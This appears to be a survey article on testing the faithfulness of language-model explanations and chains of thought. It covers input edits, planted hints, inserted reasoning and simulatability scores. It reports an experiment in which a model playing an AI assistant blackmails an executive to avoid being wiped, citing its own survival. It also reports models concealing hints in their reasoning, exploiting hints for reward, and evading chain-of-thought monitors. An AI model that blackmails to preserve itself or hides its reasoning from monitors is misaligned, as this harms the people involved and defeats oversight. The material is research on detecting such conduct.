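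They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates with identical CVs but different names. Models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender in such cases. On average, the reasons in the chains of thought statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male candidates. A sentence saying that the name affected the decision would explain it better than most of what the model wrote.

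If a claim can be true without the model ever having written it, the experimenter needs a way to find out whether it is true. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues that counterfactual inputs provide one. If they show that the model's output depends on something, the experimenter can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to concepts such as a candidate's gender, which may be spread over many words. It compares the effect of changing each concept with how often the explanations mention it.

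Parcalabescu and Frank would call this a test of self-consistency. They compare testing a model's internals to using a lie detector, which measures signals such as blood pressure that a suspect cannot easily suppress. *The Probabilities Also Matter* replies that internal tests can fail too. One method for finding knowledge in a model's activations picked up features that had nothing to do with knowledge. The disagreement is partly about how much of the model's internal process an explanation must describe. Changing the input can show whether age affected a diagnosis, but not whether the model retrieved a similar case or weighed up risk factors.

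The permissive view also requires agreement about what a text claims. *Walk the Talk?* counts omissions as claims, so an explanation that cites the candidates' personal traits but not their gender implies that gender did not matter. Zaman and Srivastava reply that an incomplete explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed for leaving out a hint were rated faithful by other tests. An experimenter who writes synthetic explanations can avoid this dispute by stating the claim outright, as in "The candidate's gender did not affect the decision."

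One advantage of self-explanations is that a model can build up a track record. If it has explained itself accurately in hundreds of tested cases, that is some reason to trust its next explanation of a similar case. An experimenter's correct guess gives no such reason to trust the next guess, so each one needs its own test. But this difference concerns the reliability of the source, and an explanation can be true even if it began as a guess.

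### What experimenters do with the text

Zaman and Srivastava sort tests by whether the experimenter changes the input, the explanation or the model's internals. Sorting them by what happens to the explanation's text is more useful for finding out which explanations each test can handle.

In some tests, the experimenter changes the input, asks the model for a new explanation, and checks whether it reflects the change. These tests require explanations written by the model. If a researcher wrote the original explanation, the researcher would also have to write the new one, and comparing the two would show how the researcher explains things.

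In feed-back tests, the experimenter puts the explanation, or an altered version of it, into the model's context and records what the model does next. Tests that corrupt a chain of thought are an example. The model must be able to understand the text, since otherwise the test only measures how it reacts to gibberish. If the test is meant to show how the model ordinarily reasons, the text should also be on-policy.

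An experimenter can instead give the explanation to a person or another program to use in predicting the model's behaviour. The model need not be able to write the explanation or understand it. Mayne and colleagues could therefore score explanations that other models had written, which helped observers almost as much as the model's own. Someone other than the model also interprets the text when an experimenter compares a stated reason with the measured effect of an input, so that test doesn't depend on the model's abilities either.

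Finally, researchers can compare the explanation with the model's internals. They need to find in the activations what the explanation refers to, and show that it affected the output. The explanation does not need to have come from an activation reader.

| What experimenters do with the text | Must the model be likely to write it? | Must its content be decodable from activations? | Must the model understand it? |
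|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a new explanation | Yes, because the model has to write the new version | No | Not as a separate condition |
| Feed the text back to the model | Yes, if the result is to show its ordinary reasoning | No | Yes |
| Let a third party read it | No | No | No, but the third party must |
| Compare it with the model's internals | No | Yes, and the model must also use that content | No |

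Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, which compares attributions for the answer and the explanation, does not fit neatly into one row. An experimenter can calculate attributions for any text, but if the model would never have written the text, they show what would have made words more likely that the model was not going to choose.

### Inserting likely and unlikely sentences

*Thought Branches* directly compares on-policy and off-policy text in feed-back tests. In its main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads emails showing that the company will wipe Alex's system at 5 pm, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to reveal the affair.

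Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. To measure the importance of a sentence, they kept everything before it and had the model write the rest again, 100 times. They then compared the outcomes in runs where the new sentence said something different with the outcomes when the original sentence was in place. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcome probabilities, P and Q:

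D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

It is zero when the probabilities are identical.

A model may return to a removed idea later in the chain. The researchers therefore removed the idea again whenever it came back, counted how many rounds it survived, and recalculated its importance using only chains that no longer contained it. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" lasted only about one to four rounds and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, with only two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% would give a divergence of about 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

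The models wrote the sentences about survival themselves, but those sentences had almost no effect on the decision. Self-preservation could still have mattered, because a concern with survival inside the model could have produced both the sentence and the threat. Removing the sentence would then have little effect. Macar and colleagues do not regard the finding as definitive.

They then tried to steer the models away from blackmail, and from exposing private information in a similar whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that raised alternatives, consequences, doubts or ethical concerns, or that called for a pause or questioned the current approach. For each chain, they used the five positions where a sentence had mattered most. The off-policy sentences came from three sources:

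- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' chains of thought.
- They took some from the same model's chains in other runs.

To get on-policy sentences, the researchers stopped the chain of thought at the chosen point and had the model write a batch of possible next sentences. A program compared these by meaning and kept those that expressed, for example, doubt. The inserted sentence was therefore one the model had just written in that context.

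The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The researchers also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and classified the model's immediate reaction. The table shows the share of insertions after which the model substantially changed its plan, including results from another experiment on mathematics problems.

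| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Other models | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other runs | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in context | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences led to a change of plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than off-policy ones. The models ignored about 25 to 28% of off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of resampled ones, but they reacted to most off-policy sentences, usually by changing course. Models therefore do not simply disregard text they would not have written, at least over the next few words.

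The large difference in final decisions must have come from the kind of change or from what happened later in the chain. A change of plan is not necessarily an improvement. In one example, the model had just noted that only Kyle could start the wipe when the researchers inserted the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour so that the company would remove him in time. This counted as a change of plan, though the model was still using the affair to prevent the wipe.

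The sentences also differed in how well they fitted the context. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to the model's idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would have fitted almost anywhere. A specific objection may be more persuasive than a vague one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being off-policy.

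Macar and colleagues checked whether insertions only need probable words to be effective. They gave an AI agent access to the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens and had it write insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences. They conclude that matching the model's own distribution of text matters more than the probability of individual tokens. A good match could include both the model's writing style and the relevance of the objection, and this check does not separate the two.

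The advantage of on-policy text seems to vary by subject. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones, and resampled sentences had no visible effect in 32.3% of cases, the highest rate of any source. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. Unlike an objection to a half-formed scheme, which has to address that scheme, an objection to a step in a calculation makes sense wherever it comes from.

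### How to read a reaction to foreign text

When an experimenter inserts an off-policy explanation and the answer stays the same, there are at least two possible reasons. The explanation may cite something that does not affect the answer, or the model may have corrected for a sentence it was unlikely to write. The second possibility is serious, because in the blackmail experiments doubts and ethical concerns had almost no effect when inserted off-policy but large effects when the model phrased them itself.

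A changed answer is more informative, and off-policy text can change behaviour. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot controller that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then acts. When the instruction named the wrong thing, inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Inserting wrong reasoning after a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. But a change in action after a new reason is inserted shows that the model responds to that reason, which may not be the one behind the original action.

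Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether models notice foreign text in a chain of thought. They edited half of the chains they gave to four open reasoning models and asked the models which ones had changed. Accuracy was generally only a little above chance, even when the edit replaced the whole chain with another model's. The models were no better at spotting edits to their own chains than to other models' chains. When told that someone had inserted a step, though, they could often say where, with accuracies from 42.5% to 89.5%, probably because an irrelevant step stands out to any reader.

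A model that does not report an edit may still react to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when a Llama model explicitly judged whether someone else had started its answer, it did not rely on the internal surprise signal that raises its entropy. They could reverse the judgement by changing stored information about the question, and the change worked just as well without the part that represents surprise. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models recognized inserted text as foreign, and that models often returned to their own view without saying they had noticed anything.

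Feed-back tests can still be informative about synthetic explanations if the experimenter compares texts that the model is equally unlikely to produce. For example, the experimenter could write two sentences with similar length, style and perplexity that differ only in the reason they give. If the model responds differently to them, the unfamiliarity of the text is unlikely to be the cause. The comparison still shows only which reason influences the model more when someone states it.

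These problems arise when the explanation enters the model's context, which does not happen in every test. In the case of the two heart patients, a third party can read that age decided the first verdict, predict the second, and compare the prediction with the model's actual verdict. The model receives only an ordinary patient's profile, so even an unusual explanation cannot affect its output. The test would work the same way if the explanation came from a cardiologist who had never seen the model's reasoning.

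## Changing the input and checking the new explanation

The cardiologist's explanation may be right about the model, but asking the cardiologist to explain a second verdict would mostly test the cardiologist. When the model writes its own explanations, an experimenter can test them in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and record the answer.
2. Change one thing in the input and run the model again.
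3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed, on the assumption that the edit changed it.
4. Read the model's explanation of the new answer and check whether it mentions the edit.

If raising a patient's age turns "no heart disease" into "heart disease" and the new explanation cites only cholesterol, the explanation fails.

The fourth step makes sense only for text the model generates itself, while the first three also work for claims written by someone else.

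Even for self-explanations, the procedure grades the explanation of the changed input. *Walk the Talk?* points out that this grade may not reflect how faithfully the model explained its answer to the original input.

### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) used the procedure on T5-base, a small language model that they had trained to answer questions and explain its answers. In one task, the model judged whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model correctly switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't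 mention the suit's colour.

To find such words, the researchers trained a second network to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Each method tried four words in each of four positions. Across three tasks, the search found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 37%, 52% and 59% of examples in the worst-scoring setups. These figures don't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful, because each example had many chances to fail and a longer search would have found more failures.

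An inserted word can also make a sentence incoherent, which makes it unclear what a good explanation should mention. In one setup, the explanations left out 60% of the random words that changed an answer, compared with 46% of the words that the trained network proposed. Atanasova and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the random words were rare in the data. *The Probabilities Also Matter* used a language model to keep only the most sensible 20% of edits, but some incoherent text remained. In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues inspected such edits by hand and kept only the best 5%.

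Even a natural edit can affect an answer for reasons that are hard to see. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and judged whether the man was outdoors. It gave 99.8% probability to "neither". When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "yes" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. They call this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" mattered. But the word may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation is accurate but incomplete. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can shift a model's focus this way, but they presume that such cases are rare and that an explanation should mention the edit anyway.

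Their other test uses the explanation itself as an input. A model had judged that people talking outside a building might or might not be having a chat before work, and its explanation was, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers gave the two halves of this explanation to the model as a new pair of sentences. The model then judged that "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking", which contradicts its explanation.

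This reconstruction test doesn't need a new explanation, so it could also check a sentence that someone else wrote. But it needs explanations with a predictable form, such as "X is the same as Y". Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild inputs for only 39 to 45% of the sentence pairs, and roughly a fifth of those failed the test. They could not construct the test for one of their three tasks.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations that are themselves changed inputs. The model rewrites the text so that its answer should change, and the researchers run the new version to see whether it does. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. An experimenter could check an edit from any other source the same way.

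### Relating mentions to the size of the effect

A model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since the explanation will then always contain the inserted word. The test also counts an edit as having an effect only if it changes the model's answer. An edit that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% therefore counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

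*The Probabilities Also Matter* deals with both problems by measuring a correlation. For each inserted word, it records whether the explanation mentions the word (1 or 0) and how far the word shifted the model's output probabilities. The measure of the shift is the total variation distance between the probabilities before, P, and after, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a model is certain of "neither" and, after an insertion, gives 2.8% to "neither" and 97.2% to "contradiction". Both probabilities moved by 0.972, so the distance is also 0.972. A model's score is the correlation, over many insertions, between these distances and whether the explanation mentions the inserted text.

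For example, suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.97. If they mention the first and the third, it is 0.16. If they mention all four, the mentions do not vary and the correlation is undefined, so repeating the whole input no longer gets a good score.

The two measures ranked the tasks in opposite order for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its explanations left out 24% of the words that had changed its answer on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and 29% on the sentence-pair task, so the multiple-choice explanations were slightly better by this measure. They were worse by the correlation, which was 0.08 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The multiple-choice explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned important and unimportant words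 about equally often.

Siegel and colleagues later tested 75 models and found that the correlation has a weakness of its own. It depends on how rare the important edits are, which is mostly the experimenter's doing. They showed this with a simpler version of the score that records only whether the answer changed. Let t be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, f the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others. Then:

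score = √k (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)]

In one of the tasks, only 1.4% of insertions changed a large Qwen model's answer. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models, one that writes long explanations and one that writes short ones.

| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned (t) | Other words mentioned (f) | Score if half of all words change the answer | Score if 1.4% do |
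|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Short | 40% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The long explanations score higher when important words are common and lower when they are rare, even though neither model has changed. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted t against f for each length. The area under the curve doesn't depend on k. It ranges from 0.5, where mentions carry no information, to 1.

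Larger models scored higher within each family. Siegel and colleagues caution that the tasks were common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons probably sound good to people. The trend therefore doesn't show how larger models would explain an answer when people would object to the real reason.

### Editing whole concepts

Users are more likely to care whether a job candidate's sex swayed a model than whether the word "greyish" did. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden influences of this more serious kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted biases in prompts, for example by putting the correct answers to sample questions in the same position or attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the planted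 biases.

Turpin and colleagues also wrote questions that invite a model to choose between two people based on a stereotype. Each question contains weak evidence about both people, which the model can cite instead of the stereotype. The researchers tested for specific biases they already suspected. *Walk the Talk?* (by Matton, Ness and colleagues) applies its comparison of effects and mentions to every concept in a question, so it can also find unsuspected biases.

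In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

To apply this to a whole dataset, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, suggest other values for them, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test then answered each version 50 times. The effect of a concept C is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed and original questions, averaged over the changed values c′:

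effect(C) = average over c′ of D(P(answer | changed question) ‖ P(answer | original question))

GPT-4o also judged which concepts each explanation presented as influential. A concept's mention rate is the share of explanations, across both the original and the changed questions, that present it as influential. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their mention rates.

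Fifty answers per version still give noisy estimates, and a question may contain only three concepts, which is too few for a reliable correlation. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the questions together. It assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender matters in most hiring questions, for example, weak evidence that it matters in another one becomes more credible. A second hierarchical model assumes that the correlations are similar across questions.

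One stereotype question, about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, shows what the method can find. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. The table gives the estimated effects and mention rates for two of the three models tested.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Mention rate, GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Mention rate, GPT-4o |
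|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, the correlation between the effects and mention rates in the table is −0.50. The researchers' estimate is −0.34, because the Bayesian model pulls each question's score towards the dataset average. The 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so this one question doesn't establish much.

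The individual edits are more informative. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the actions were just as ambiguous, but both models often chose the man who asked for help, so ambiguity can't have been the only reason they had answered "undetermined". *Walk the Talk?* suggests that safety training taught the models to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity, and that the explanations hid this.

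A different edit, which swapped the men's wealth, revealed a bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. This bias runs against the usual stereotype, so a test for that stereotype could have missed it.

Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is weak evidence that the older model's explanations were more faithful. *Walk the Talk?* also argues that GPT-3.5's failures may be more harmful than its score suggests, because its explanations more often hid the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of caution.

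On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

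The method can underestimate the effect of overlapping concepts. If a patient's symptoms and test results point to the same disease, removing either may leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses both. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest changing several correlated concepts at once. They also report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing questions or judging explanations.

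### Hints in the prompt

Planted hints avoid much of the work of finding concepts, because the experimenter knows exactly what was added. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gave multiple-choice questions to reasoning models with and without a hint. They used six kinds:

- The user says which answer they think is right.
- The conversation contains an earlier answer, supposedly from the model.
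- In ten worked examples and the real question, a black square marks one option.
- Data attached to the question includes an answer.
- The prompt contains what looks like leaked code for grading the answer.
- The prompt says that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system and gives the answer.

If the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Young reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left it out were longer than those that acknowledged it. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

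Some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint, and Chen and colleagues corrected for these. Suppose a model first answers (A) and the hint points to (B). If 6% of its answers change to (C) or (D), which cannot be due to the hint, then about 3% presumably changed to (B) by chance too. The correction assumes that chance switches are equally likely to end on any of the other options.

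Young repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which were worded more explicitly than those Chen and colleagues had used. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters a model used for each token explained little of the difference.

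These rates depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young's other method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judges. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for hints from a professor, compared with 53.9% from the Claude judge for the same hints. Much of this gap probably arises because a chain can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. Such a chain passes a keyword search but can fail with a judge that looks for reliance on the hint.

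The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. The figures don't establish concealment, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but someone who reads only the answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

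A hint test can show that a model's chain of thought left out an influence, but not that the steps it gives are false. In "nudged reasoning", for example, the hint may only make the model less likely to reconsider. The written steps may then be the ones the model followed, with only the reason it stopped there left out. That omission still matters to a reader who wants to know how the model would answer without the hint.

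### Newer models and their system cards

Hint tests also depend on models following the hints. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication of the work by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic had reported that models no longer did so. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and capabilities, Anthropic reported that the model used clues "in some settings essentially not at all". In a later system card, the company said it had no workable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

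The replication covered ten Claude models and twenty others, and all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaked grading code was the most effective wrong hint, while a user's opinion had almost no effect. The black square still led the model to choose a wrong option on 24% of eligible questions.

The results are less precise when hints change fewer answers. If a hint changes 20 answers and half of the explanations for those answers mention it, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Experimenters can compensate by using more questions or harder ones.

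The replication also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the researchers could show a correct hint only on questions that a model had first got wrong, and a model that retries such a question often finds the right answer without relying on the hint. These switches all end on the hinted option, so the correction for chance misses them, as it assumes that switches are spread evenly across the options. When the researchers asked each question five times without the hint and dropped those that the model ever got right, the gap shrank to 19 points. Young describes a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low rate of acknowledgement may therefore partly reflect which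 hints the experimenter chose.

An automated research system ran the replication's experiments, and the replication's human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. DeepSeek-R1 looked much more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to theirs when the older Claude 3 Opus was the judge. Many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models, for example, followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but the summaries could have left out mentions that were in the full reasoning.

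Recent reports from developers focus instead on whether a model can hide its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on "chain-of-thought controllability" but none on reasoning faithfulness. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade programs that monitor their chains of thought, mostly in tests where they were instructed to do so.

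These tests measure how well a model can hide a hint when told to. Being good or bad at this doesn't determine whether the model mentions hints in ordinary use, so that has to be measured separately, without asking the model to conceal anything.

### The case against perturbation tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues reject the whole approach for self-explanations, including the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues. Theirs is an opinion paper with no experiments. Besides their objections about varying answers, trivial edits and learned knowledge, they argue that an unnatural edit can provoke a refusal, and that artificial inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit, such as signs that it wrote the text itself. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

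The variation between runs is a serious problem for an experiment that runs each question once, as Young's did. It matters much less for *Walk the Talk?*, which compares two sets of 50 answers. If a model chooses a nurse by something like a weighted coin toss, repeated runs reveal the weights, and swapping the candidates' sexes shows whether those weights depend on gender.

Models can change their answers after trivial edits, so these experiments need a control. Suppose a hint changes 12% of answers. If adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length changes 2%, most of the hint's effect is due to what it says, but if the irrelevant sentence changes 11%, hardly any of it is. Chen and colleagues' correction for chance serves a similar purpose, although the replication shows that it fails for correct hints. Without a control, an experimenter may judge an explanation unfaithful for omitting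 a word whose meaning didn't affect the answer.

Reliance on learned knowledge mainly affects tests that delete information, since the model can fill the gap with what it expects to find there. A swap leaves no gap. When the man and woman applying for the nursing job exchange sexes, both versions of the question still state each applicant's sex. Refusals also need separate treatment. In the bake-sale question, the answer "undetermined" was itself a cautious response to the men's wealth, so discarding refusals and near-refusals would have removed the main finding.

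The worry about artificial inputs applies to *Walk the Talk?*, where GPT-4o both rewrote the questions and was one of the models tested. GPT-4o might respond differently to questions written in its own style. To check this, the researchers could have it rewrite questions while keeping every concept the same, and see whether the answers change. Simple swaps of names or sexes avoid this problem because they don't need a language model.

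An experimenter can include the same request for an explanation with the original and the changed input, so that any effect of the request is present in both cases. The results then apply to the model when it is asked to explain itself, which is also when users see its explanations.

The objections therefore apply more to verdicts based on one edit and one run than to changing inputs in general. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so their proposal also needs a test of faithfulness. When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can do little to find unfaithful explanations except change the input and see what happens.

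## Measuring whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Tests that look for mentions depend on someone deciding what counts as a mention. In another kind of test, an observer reads the explanation and predicts how the model will answer a changed input. If the explanation makes the prediction more accurate, it carries some information about the model, whatever its wording. Researchers call this property simulatability, because the observer simulates the model. The observer can be a person or another language model, which researchers call a simulator or predictor.

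### Explanations that give the answer away

In the simplest version, the observer uses the explanation to predict the answer it explains. This test is flawed because an explanation such as "The patient has heart disease because of his age" contains the answer, so the observer can copy it without learning anything about how the model decides.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how often explanations leak the answer. In two datasets of explanations written by people, a simulator could work out the answer from the explanation alone in about 85% and 97% of cases. They didn't consider leakage a fault, since it is hard to give a reason for an answer without revealing the answer. But it makes the simulator's raw accuracy nearly useless as a measure of an explanation's quality.

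Their correction has two parts. For each example, they subtracted the simulator's success with the input alone from its success with the input and the explanation, which gives 1, 0 or −1. They then averaged these differences separately for explanations that leaked the answer and those that didn't, and took the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ (average gain if leaking + average gain if not leaking)

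Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The plain average gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

Before the adjustment, the simulator was right on 92% of common-sense questions with one model's explanations and 90% with human ones. After it, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crowd workers didn't make this adjustment when they rated explanations, and the best predictor of how highly they rated one was whether it leaked the answer.

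The method becomes fragile when nearly all the explanations leak, because the few that don't leak determine half the score. There are ten of these in the example above, and at a leakage rate of 97% there would be three in every hundred.

### Asking about a related input

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by having observers predict the model's answer to a different question from the one it had explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation doesn't contain the model's answer about penguins, so the observer has to apply the stated reason.

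GPT-4, for example, answered that BLT sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

To apply this at scale, the researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer and defined the explanation's precision as the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as the explanation implied. They also measured how varied the remaining questions were, since an explanation can be precise just because it covers little.

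Precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a check, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The test can therefore detect explanations that support an answer the model rejected. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, though, because a coin toss would get half of the yes/no questions right and a well-informed reader might get 80% without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues add that some follow-up questions test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. For example, a model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. Predicting how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill also requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar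 bill's weight.

### Normalized simulatability gain

The measure that Mayne and colleagues propose adds the missing baseline and uses closer questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question.
3. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, and predicts the model's new answer.
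4. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation added.
5. The model answers the new question, and the researchers score both predictions.

Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them. Then:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which means they close 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The same six-point increase from 50% would be a gain of only 0.12. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor. When A₀, the accuracy without explanations, is close to 1, the denominator is tiny and the result becomes very noisy.

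The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of real or realistic people, such as heart patients, bank customers and employees who might leave their jobs, and the paired records differ in at most two features. The seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried the concept edits from *Walk the Talk?* on the breast cancer data, one edited record described a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

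The researchers used five language models as predictors and averaged their results. The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows some of these gains.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
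| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
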